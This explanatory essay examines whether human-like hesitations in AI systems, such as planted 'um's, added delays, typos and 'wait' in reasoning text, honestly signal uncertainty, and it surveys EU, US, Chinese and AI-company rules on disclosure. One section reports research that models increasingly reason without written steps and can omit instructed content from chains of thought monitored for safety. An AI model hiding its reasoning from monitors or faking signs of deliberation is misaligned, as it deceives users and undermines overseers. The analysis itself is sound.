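A system that denies being a machine also removes the simplest protection against a misleading cue. Anyone who wonders about a caller's odd pause can ask whether they are speaking to a machine, and an honest answer will correct the mistake. This is a reason to require honest answers, but they should not replace disclosure, because they help only people who already have doubts, and convincing hesitations give fewer people a reason to ask.

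## Can a machine's hesitation be honest?

Listeners tend to hear doubt in an "um", even from a synthetic voice, and some users read a delay as deliberation. Knowing that an assistant is a machine doesn't tell them whether an "um" before a date means the date is doubtful, or whether a long pause means the system worked harder. A designer who adds either one therefore gives people information about the system's competence that may be false.

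A hesitation is honest if it varies with something real in the system and people take it as a sign of roughly that thing. Some of Duplex's "uh"s met only the first condition. Google's engineers put them where two units of sound fitted together badly, but a receptionist would have heard them as doubt about the booking.

### Two assistants that say "um"

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It says "um" before 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%). A second assistant gives the same answers and says "um" just as often, but its software inserts the sound at random.

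| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative "um": hesitant answers | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Informative "um": fluent answers | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Random "um": hesitant answers | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Random "um": fluent answers | 64 | 16 | 80% |

Someone who expects the first pattern from the second assistant will distrust its hesitant answers, which are twice as reliable as they seem, and trust its fluent answers too much.

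Suppose a listener accepts every fluent answer and works out the hesitant ones alone, getting 60% of those right. They end up with 84 right answers if the "um" is informative (72 accepted and 12 worked out) and 76 if it is random. Accepting every answer would give 80 in both cases, so relying on the "um" helps only if it is informative. The listener can't tell whether it is from a single conversation unless they already know the answers.

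Whether an assistant's hesitation is honest depends on how much more often it hesitates before wrong answers than before right ones, not on how often it hesitates overall. The first assistant is six times as likely to say "um" before a wrong answer as before a right one, while the second is equally likely to say it before either. A company could measure this for its own product by marking a few thousand answers as right or wrong and comparing how often the assistant hesitates before each kind.

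### Waits, added delays and typos

A wait is honest if the system is really computing and people take the wait to mean only that. It is a much poorer guide to how carefully the system worked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and found that between 17% and 48% of the models' written reasoning came after they had reached a first answer. This extra text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

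The models took longer to reach a first answer on harder problems, so this part of the wait did reflect difficulty. But they re-examined their answers more on easier problems. A user who sees only the total wait can't separate the two parts.

An added delay fails the test if users think it reflects work. Tan and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people using image generators often thought a longer wait meant the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical images more highly after it. Basing the delay on the length of the reply ties it to something real, but this doesn't help much because users can already see the length and don't think the pause reflects it.

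A planted typo is not an honest signal because it does not reflect anything happening in the system. A designer could make typos more common before doubtful answers, but readers would still blame carelessness or a slip of the finger and so misunderstand an informative cue. The random self-edits on Zhou and Hu's platform are not honest either. A visible revision would be honest if the system had started to answer, found a mistake and replaced it.

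### "Wait" and "hmm" in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models produce hesitations that nobody scripted. Their chain of thought, the text they write while working through a problem, is full of remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check" and "Hmm". Many products let users read some of this text, which looks like a person having second thoughts. Whether the hesitation is honest depends on whether these remarks appear when the model is having difficulty, not on whether they help the model overcome it.

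The evidence on the first question is fairly encouraging. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model would begin a new paragraph of reasoning with "wait". For one version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese reasoning model, that probability averaged 25.75% when the final answer was wrong and 15.40% when it was right, a ratio of about 1.7. If the imaginary assistant's "um" had these rates, its hesitant answers would be right 71% of the time and its fluent ones 82%. So "wait" carries some information about whether an answer is right, but much less than the "um" in the example.

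d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at something more substantial than single words. They used GPT-4o to find places where a model abandoned one strategy for another halfway through a problem, often with a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". They had hoped to learn whether these shifts were moments of insight. The shifts appeared in only about 6% of more than a million pieces of reasoning, and answers that followed them were much less accurate.

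| Model, on maths problems | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 20% |

The DeepSeek-R1 figures are the least certain, because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that the model's shifts were extremely rare. Hard problems also cause both shifts and errors. When the researchers compared a smaller Qwen model's attempts at the same problem, the gap fell from 18 points to about 8.

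They conclude that shifts are symptoms of instability and that models don't correct themselves this way. This supports the honesty of the cue, because a visible shift reflects real instability. Even if the shift doesn't help the model, it gives a user who sees it a reason to check the answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal activity, using a probe, a small program that estimates from that activity which answer the model will give. In 215 of 522 attempts at multiple-choice questions, the probe gave at least 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's final answer from start to finish, while the model kept writing as if it were still working the answer out. Backtracking and sudden realisations were twice as common in the other attempts. The paper concludes that these moments are genuine when they appear, but "usually genuine" would be safer, since they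 still occurred half as often when the model's answer hardly changed.

The link with uncertainty also depends on the task. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured how evenly a model spread its probabilities over possible next words, a rough indicator of how unsure it is. More uncertain attempts contained more shifts on cryptic crosswords but fewer on maths. Someone who learned to read a model's hesitations on one kind of problem could misread them on another.

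### Do the words do any work?

One way to test whether a model's hesitation words contribute to its reasoning is to ban them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped models from producing "wait", "hmm", "however" and similar words. On three maths competitions, the model QwQ-32B wrote 16% to 31% less. Its accuracy rose on two of them and fell by two points on the third. Accuracy suffered more on tasks involving images, and on one of these a smaller model dropped from 34.75% to 27.5%. The models still checked their work under the ban. In the example that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the model did so less often and at more useful points.

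Hwang and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they suppressed the words associated with wrong answers, accuracy fell by 3.7 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.6 for QwQ-32B. However, they used a separate list for each model, and QwQ's included "the", "in" and "if" but not "wait", so its result is weak evidence about hesitation. The DeepSeek list did include "wait", but also "but", "in" and "if", so some of that model's drop could have come from losing ordinary words.

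In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual reasoning steps instead of words. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without them. A step's score is the average of the two changes in confidence. In a recent large model, Kimi-K2.6, about 35% of steps on a standard set of maths problems scored 0.005 or less, meaning that changing them moved the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%.

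Some of these decorative steps were checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps but left a correct verification step in place. The model did not use the verification and gave the wrong answer. A user reading "let me double-check" would have assumed that the check affected the answer. Kang and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Over 90% of the models' reflections after a first answer confirmed it, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. A check that finds nothing wrong can still be a real check, but Zhao and colleagues' example shows that it isn't always one.

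However, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified internal features that make a model more or less likely to write "wait". By changing many of these features directly, they could make the model start again, recall earlier knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check. The internal state before "wait" therefore affects what the model writes next, whereas an "um" inserted by a random number generator has no such connection to the text that follows.

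Adding a hesitation to a model's reasoning can improve its accuracy. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had a small model answer maths problems, then try again after they added "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain may come more from the second attempt than from the word "wait", since every version of the added sentence asked the model to reconsider. Still, the added "wait" leads the model to do more work, unlike an "um" inserted into a finished reply.

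Models can also learn to express hesitation without learning the reasoning behind it. Hwang and colleagues compared the DeepSeek model, trained on about 800,000 examples of reasoning, with one trained on about 1,000. Before the point where the right answer suddenly became likely, the second model wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as the DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek model's "wait"s were about four times as likely to come shortly before a large jump towards the right answer. The model trained on fewer examples resembles Hassan and colleagues' speech system, which learned where people hesitate but had none of their reasons for hesitating.

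### Reasoning that no longer needs writing down

A model's written reasoning can show users its doubts only if the model does its reasoning there. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published evidence that this is becoming less true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is mainly about catching AI agents before they do harm, often by having another model read their reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

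One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

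A model that can do this does not need to write "hmm, let me think" on a five-minute problem. It may still write the phrase because it learned to, and may do so more often when it is unsure. But users have less reason to think they are watching the model work out the answer.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as a safeguard. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so its result doesn't show how often models hide things in ordinary use. But it suggests that a company could increasingly have a model leave its doubts out of the text users read. Adding doubts for effect may be just as easy, though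 AISI did not test that.

The trend will probably continue. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, which is what developers first train them to do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase models' control over what they write.

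### Saying "I'm not sure"

If a system has a reason to doubt an answer, its designers can have it state the doubt in words. A phrase like "I'm not sure of the year" tells the listener which part of the answer is uncertain, unlike an "um."

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine introduced answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The first-person wording reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. It is also more humanlike than the impersonal wording, so a humanlike cue can be useful when it conveys information.

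*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing informativeness. People read a model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be right. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the explanations were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own confidence, people's estimates improved and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in both studies are now old, but the results are mainly about how people respond to words.

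Uncertainty expressed in words can fail the test as badly as an "um". A notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes is true, but because it never changes, it doesn't help users decide which replies to check. Saying "I'm not sure" at random would be worse than saying "um" at random, because the system would be making a false statement about itself.

A display can be more exact than hesitation. In the invented example, the first assistant could show "40%" beside its hesitant answers and "90%" beside the others, so users wouldn't have to guess how much doubt an "um" signalled. Displays can also use colour. Tan and colleagues describe a study in which coloured highlights marked confidence levels, omissions and disputed claims, and slowed readers down enough to encourage them to read critically. Readers skimmed when there were too few highlights and found too many a burden.

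A false explanation can also lead listeners to discount an honest cue. Kirkland and colleagues tested a synthetic lecturer that lost less credibility for its repetitions when it apologised for being anxious, although the voice had no anxiety. If the repetitions had been a real sign of unreliable material, the apology would have reduced listeners' justified doubt.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

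Honest hesitation depends on the system having some sign that an answer may be wrong. Research on this usually starts with calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that training GPT-4 to be a helpful assistant made its calibration worse.

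An assistant's hesitation is honest only if the assistant is calibrated and can also separate its likely mistakes from its likely successes. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and claims 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence, like a random "um", doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Reasoning models seem able to hesitate honestly to some extent. Hwang and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The ratings closely tracked the balance between words like "therefore" and words like "wait" in the models' reasoning. This shows that a model's stated confidence agrees with the wording of its reasoning, but both could still be poor guides to whether its answer is correct.

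Their next experiment is a better guide. They had each model attempt each of 30 hard competition problems 32 times, discarded the fifth of the attempts with the most hesitant wording, and combined the rest. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0%, which is two more correct answers. The less trained model improved from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more, and the DeepSeek model did not improve. The hesitations may contain a usable signal, but these results are weak evidence for it.

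*Reasoning Theater* suggests that a model's internal signal can be clearer than its text, since the probe could often detect confidence while the text still looked undecided. A designer might therefore do better to base an "um", or preferably a plain sentence, on a measurement of that signal than to rely on the hesitation in the model's own text. But a confident model can still be wrong. If it has thoroughly learned a popular misconception, there may be no internal doubt to measure.

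Designers would also have to decide how much doubt should trigger a hesitation. Suppose the first assistant became more cautious and said "um" before 80% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Only 4 wrong answers would then come without an "um", down from 8. But the listener would have to work out 40 answers alone and would finish with 80 right, the same as if they had ignored the "um", so an honest hesitation can still be too frequent to be useful.

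### Pretending for the user's benefit

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) make the best case for setting aside these concerns about honesty, in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*. They observe that deception is common in the design of computer systems, and that researchers have concentrated on preventing malicious deception and neglected the kind that helps. They call a deception benevolent when it aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They end with a remark by the researcher Gilbert Cockton that the goal of their field is to deliver value, whereas traditional disciplines have delivered truth.

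One of their examples is an early electronic telephone exchange that put callers through to a wrong number when it failed to connect a call properly. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. This is an unusual simulated human mistake because the machine's error appeared to be the user's. It is also hard to object to, since an error signal would have told callers the truth but they would still have tried again, probably with more annoyance.

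A planted "um" on a booking line might have a similar defence. It fills a silence, so the caller stays on the line and books the table. Many callers would agree to it if asked beforehand. Nobody has to decide how far to believe the voice, because the restaurant's confirmation will show whether the booking went through.

The defence fails when the user has to decide whether to believe the system. The telephone caller's false belief still led to the right action, dialling again, but a listener who trusts a randomly hesitating assistant acts wrongly on some questions and loses four right answers in a hundred. For someone asking about a medicine, the product's value lies mostly in the truth of its answers, so a designer can't trade truth for value. In discussing the paper, Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* cites the German industrial designer Dieter Rams, who held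 that a good product doesn't manipulate people with promises it can't keep. A pause that suggests careful thought is such a promise if the system did no extra thinking.

Adar and colleagues' definition requires that the deception aim to help the user, but the developer, who also gains from it, usually decides what counts as help. A company that adds a nine-second delay because replies then seem more thoughtful may sincerely believe that its customers are happier. They may well be, but they have waited longer for an answer that is no better.

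Harmless pretence can also damage honest cues. Suppose the designers of the first assistant add a random "um" to a fifth of its fluent answers to make it sound friendlier. Its hesitant answers would now be right 62% of the time, up from 40%, although no answer had improved. Its fluent answers would still be right 90% of the time. Listeners who had learned to check any answer that followed an "um" would have 36 to check instead of 20, and most of the added checks would find no error. They would probably stop checking hesitant answers, including the 12 wrong ones that the original "um" had flagged.

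## What do laws and AI companies' rules say?

The main laws on conversational AI in the EU, the United States and China don't single out planted typos, added delays or artificial "um"s. Some require companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and others prohibit misleading people by any method, which can include human-like cues. All the laws in this table were in force in December 2026.

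| Law | Whom it binds | Applies since | Does it reach the cue itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | August 2026 | Indirectly, because human-like style makes disclosure harder to avoid |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone who sells or professionally uses an AI system | February 2025 | Yes, if it manipulates people and significant harm is likely |
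| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | December 2007 | Yes, if it misleads people about a purchase |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | 1938, for deceptive practices | Yes, if it misleads people about something that matters to them |
| California's bot law | People who use bots online to sell things or win votes | July 2019 | No, disclosure is enough |
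| California's companion chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | January 2026 | Indirectly, because a misleadingly human style triggers disclosure |
| China's measures on anthropomorphic AI | Providers of emotional interaction services | July 2026 | Indirectly, because human-like style helps determine which services they cover |

### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. A provider is any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use their system's output. The maximum fine for large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

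The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect six days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) but not this duty. It also gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, audio, images and video, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These marks help software recognise a synthetic voice, but a person on the phone can't hear them, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) they don't count as telling someone that they are talking to a machine.

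The guidelines explain the duty in detail but are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duty is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Disclosure may not achieve all of this by itself. In Liao and Sundar's study, a conversational style made false answers more believable even though participants knew they were using an AI system.

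In most cases, one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough. On the phone, the notice must be spoken, since a special tone alone isn't enough. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague, and a notice only in the terms and conditions doesn't count. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions. A system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused. An AI agent that makes a booking must also disclose whom it is acting for.

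Simulated imperfections matter most to an exception in Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act. Providers don't have to disclose a system if its artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission lists writing and speech patterns, tone of voice and profile pictures among the things that affect this judgement, and limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, adds that providers should interpret the exception restrictively. A company that adds "um" to a synthetic voice therefore weakens its argument that the voice is obviously artificial. It can keep the "um", but it must then disclose the system.

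The duty doesn't cover some human-like chatbots. The guidelines exclude simple automated replies that follow fixed rules, because these are not AI systems under the Act. Angela followed a fixed script, so a company could probably use a similar chatbot without an Article 50 notice. Researchers are also exempt if they put a system into service only to test whether people can tell it from a human. Nor does the duty apply when a person properly reviews an AI draft and sends it as their own message, so someone who does this with an AI-written email roughened by Sinceerly can send it without a label.

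### Bans on misleading people

Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only under strict conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion app that used sighs and hesitations to persuade a lonely user to hand over their savings might meet these conditions. A four-second delay before a reply about a hotel room would not, because it would be unlikely to lead to significant harm.

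The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a much lower threshold. It prohibits businesses from deceiving the average consumer in a way likely to change a purchasing decision. A presentation can break this rule even if all its information is correct. The rule therefore fits simulated imperfections well, because they can mislead people without stating anything false. The European Commission also notes that the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of a service such as a subscription chatbot. If so, the seller must disclose it before the customer signs up, even if the use of AI is obvious.

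In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. In 2016 it charged the operators of the dating site Ashley Madison with, among other things, using fake profiles of women to lure customers into paying. Whether a woman is real clearly matters to a customer who pays to write to her. It would be much harder to show that a chatbot's simulated typing indicator is likely to affect customers' choices.

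A 2022 FTC staff report described dark patterns, designs that trick or steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. One example was a countdown timer for an offer that doesn't expire. Typing dots shown when a chatbot's reply is already finished are similar, because both show a process that isn't happening. But the timer pushes people to buy, while the dots usually just make them wait.

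### California's two chatbot laws

California passed its bot law in 2018, a few months after Google demonstrated Duplex. The law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people in California about whether it is a bot, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot avoids liability. Because the law applies only when the purpose is to deceive people about content, a company could hide that its sales agent is a bot, describe the product truthfully, and argue that it had complied. The law also covers only public-facing websites and apps, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary phone call.

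The companion chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must clearly tell users that it isn't. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

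Deliberate typos and filler words make a companion chatbot more likely to mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, so they can trigger California's duty to tell users it is an AI. The EU requires disclosure unless it is obvious that users are dealing with an AI. In a doubtful case, the provider has to disclose under the EU rule, while in California someone would have to show that the chatbot was misleading.

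### China's measures on human-like AI

China's main internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It covered a wide range of services, including companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026).

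China's regulator and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), the measures cover systems that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style during sustained emotional exchanges with users. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the final version excludes customer service bots and productivity tools. Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply.

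A hesitant voice is part of a human communication style, so it could help bring a service under the measures, but only if the service also involves sustained emotional interaction. A support bot would instead come under China's older rules on synthetic media. Since January 2023, those rules have required a conspicuous label on chatbots that imitate a person if people might otherwise be confused.

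### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it partly as a target rather than a claim that the models already behave this way. The current edition, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

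OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its principles, and the rank determines who can set one aside. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, reports that the February 2025 edition placed "Do not lie" at the user level and the advice to express uncertainty at the lower guideline level. That edition counted deliberately withholding important information as lying, so the principle covered some false impressions created without a false statement. A user could waive the principle, for example by asking the model to play a human in a game, but a developer (a business that builds a product on the model) could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the ranking system is fundamentally unchanged in the new edition and that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override.

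Expressions of uncertainty are therefore less protected than truthfulness in general. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed not to let personalisation override any principle above the guideline level, and encouraged but did not require developers to do the same. So a confident house style could remove "I'm not sure" from an answer without breaking this commitment, as long as the answer didn't become a lie. OpenAI has since strengthened the guidance, at least on paper. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

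Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should avoid even white lies. Claude also must not intentionally create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Businesses can give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying, because the user knows the claims aren't sincere. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that if Claude is influencing people in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

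Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an account of character and virtue. Both documents concern what a model does, and neither would govern a separate program that delays the model's finished reply or adds a typo to it. Such a program can create an impression that the model's rules would forbid the model to create in words.

AI companies' usage policies for their customers can also apply to such programs. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bans passing off generated content as purely human work to deceive people, as well as misleading claims of expertise or capability in sensitive areas such as health and law. Neither policy has a rule about typos, fillers or timing.

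### A declared support bot that plants corrected typos

Suppose an online shop's chatbot opens with "I'm an AI system", then types "refnd" and corrects it to "*refund". Article 50 of the EU AI Act permits this if the notice is clear. Disclosure also removes liability under California's bot law, and the state's companion chatbot law doesn't cover customer service. The FTC would have to show that the typo misled customers about something material, even though they had just read that the chatbot was an AI.

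The typo could still create work for the shop's provider in the EU. If a customer replied "long shift?", the provider could reasonably assume that the customer was confused, and the system would have to identify itself as an AI again. A bot that handles complaints probably needs to remind customers periodically anyway. The provider would then be maintaining both a cue that suggests a human and notices that contradict it.

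Company rules don't make clear whether a shop may put deliberate typos in Claude's messages to customers. If the shop asks Claude to write the typos, the answer depends on whether they create a false impression or are just a style, and a customer who knows Claude is an AI may take them either way. If the shop's software adds them afterwards, Claude has done nothing wrong.

### An undisclosed phone agent that says "um"

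A phone agent that calls a restaurant in the EU without saying it is an AI breaks Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, whether or not it says "um". With the disclosure, the call would comply even if the agent kept the filler words. The software company that supplies the agent is normally the "provider" and has to build in the disclosure. A business that modifies an existing system and runs it under its own name can also become a provider and take on that duty.

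US law is less clear. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under federal robocall law, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile or home phone. They must also name the business responsible at the start of the call, but they don't have to say that the voice is artificial. The consent rule generally doesn't cover calls to a restaurant's landline.

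The FTC could treat an agent's failure to disclose that it is an AI as deceptive if this affects what people decide. The evidence for such an effect is strong for sales calls, since early disclosure cut purchases by about 80% in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The argument would be harder to make for restaurant reservations, because the restaurant might have accepted the booking just as readily if it had known the caller was a machine.

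An agent built on Claude would have to admit to being an AI if the restaurant's staff sincerely asked. But the staff may not think to ask, and a business could tell the agent not to mention it without telling it to lie. For chatbots and agents that deal with the public, Anthropic's usage policy requires the business to disclose that they are AI even if nobody asks.

### An assistant that waits nine seconds to seem thoughtful

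The rules offer the least protection against added delays. Suppose an assistant that is disclosed as AI has a reply ready in two seconds but waits another seven before showing it. The user already knows it is a machine, so Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires nothing more, even though one of the article's aims is calibrated trust. The delay is also unlikely to cause the significant harm needed for a ban under Article 5.

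General consumer law applies only if the delay affects a decision that matters. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a nine-second wait made replies seem more thoughtful but didn't significantly change trust, which would help the company's defence. The company would have a weaker defence if it sold a "deep thinking" subscription whose only extra feature was the delay. Both the EU directive and the FTC Act would probably prohibit selling it, because customers would be paying for work that the system didn't do.

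The companies' own rules also don't cover the delay, because it happens after the model has finished its reply. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they do, but a model may not know that other software is holding back its reply. If a user asks why an answer took so long, the model might sincerely say that the question was hard. To avoid this, the company would have to tell the model about the delay or remove it.

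### Should the law regulate the cues themselves?

Disclosing that a caller is an AI protects people only if they notice, understand and remember the disclosure, and even then human-like cues can still influence them. A rule against simulated hesitations such as "um" might therefore protect a person with dementia better than a disclosure at the start of the call.

It also seems fair to put the burden on the company, which chose the cue and knows why it did. A shop loses little if it has to remove deliberate typos from its support bot, since they add nothing to the bot's answers.

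A law would still have to define what it bans, which is difficult because the same "um" can be useful while a system is searching and misleading when its answer is already finished. If a speech model learned to say "um" from recordings, nobody may have chosen to include it. A ban on all hesitations would also affect the simulated interviewees that Hassan and colleagues wanted for staff training, as well as people who speak through a synthetic voice and need an "um" to stop others interrupting. Regulators would have to judge thousands of small design choices, including pauses that give people time to read.

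A rule based on the designer's purpose would avoid some of these problems, but companies can nearly always give an innocent reason, such as making conversation feel natural. It would be more practical to prohibit false displays of work, such as a "thinking" label or typing indicator that stays on screen after the reply is ready. Inspectors could check compliance using company logs of when each reply was finished, without deciding whether a voice sounds too human. Companies could still pace their replies for readers, as long as they didn't present the pause as work. The rule wouldn't cover typos or fillers, because inspectors can't tell from a log how users interpreted them.
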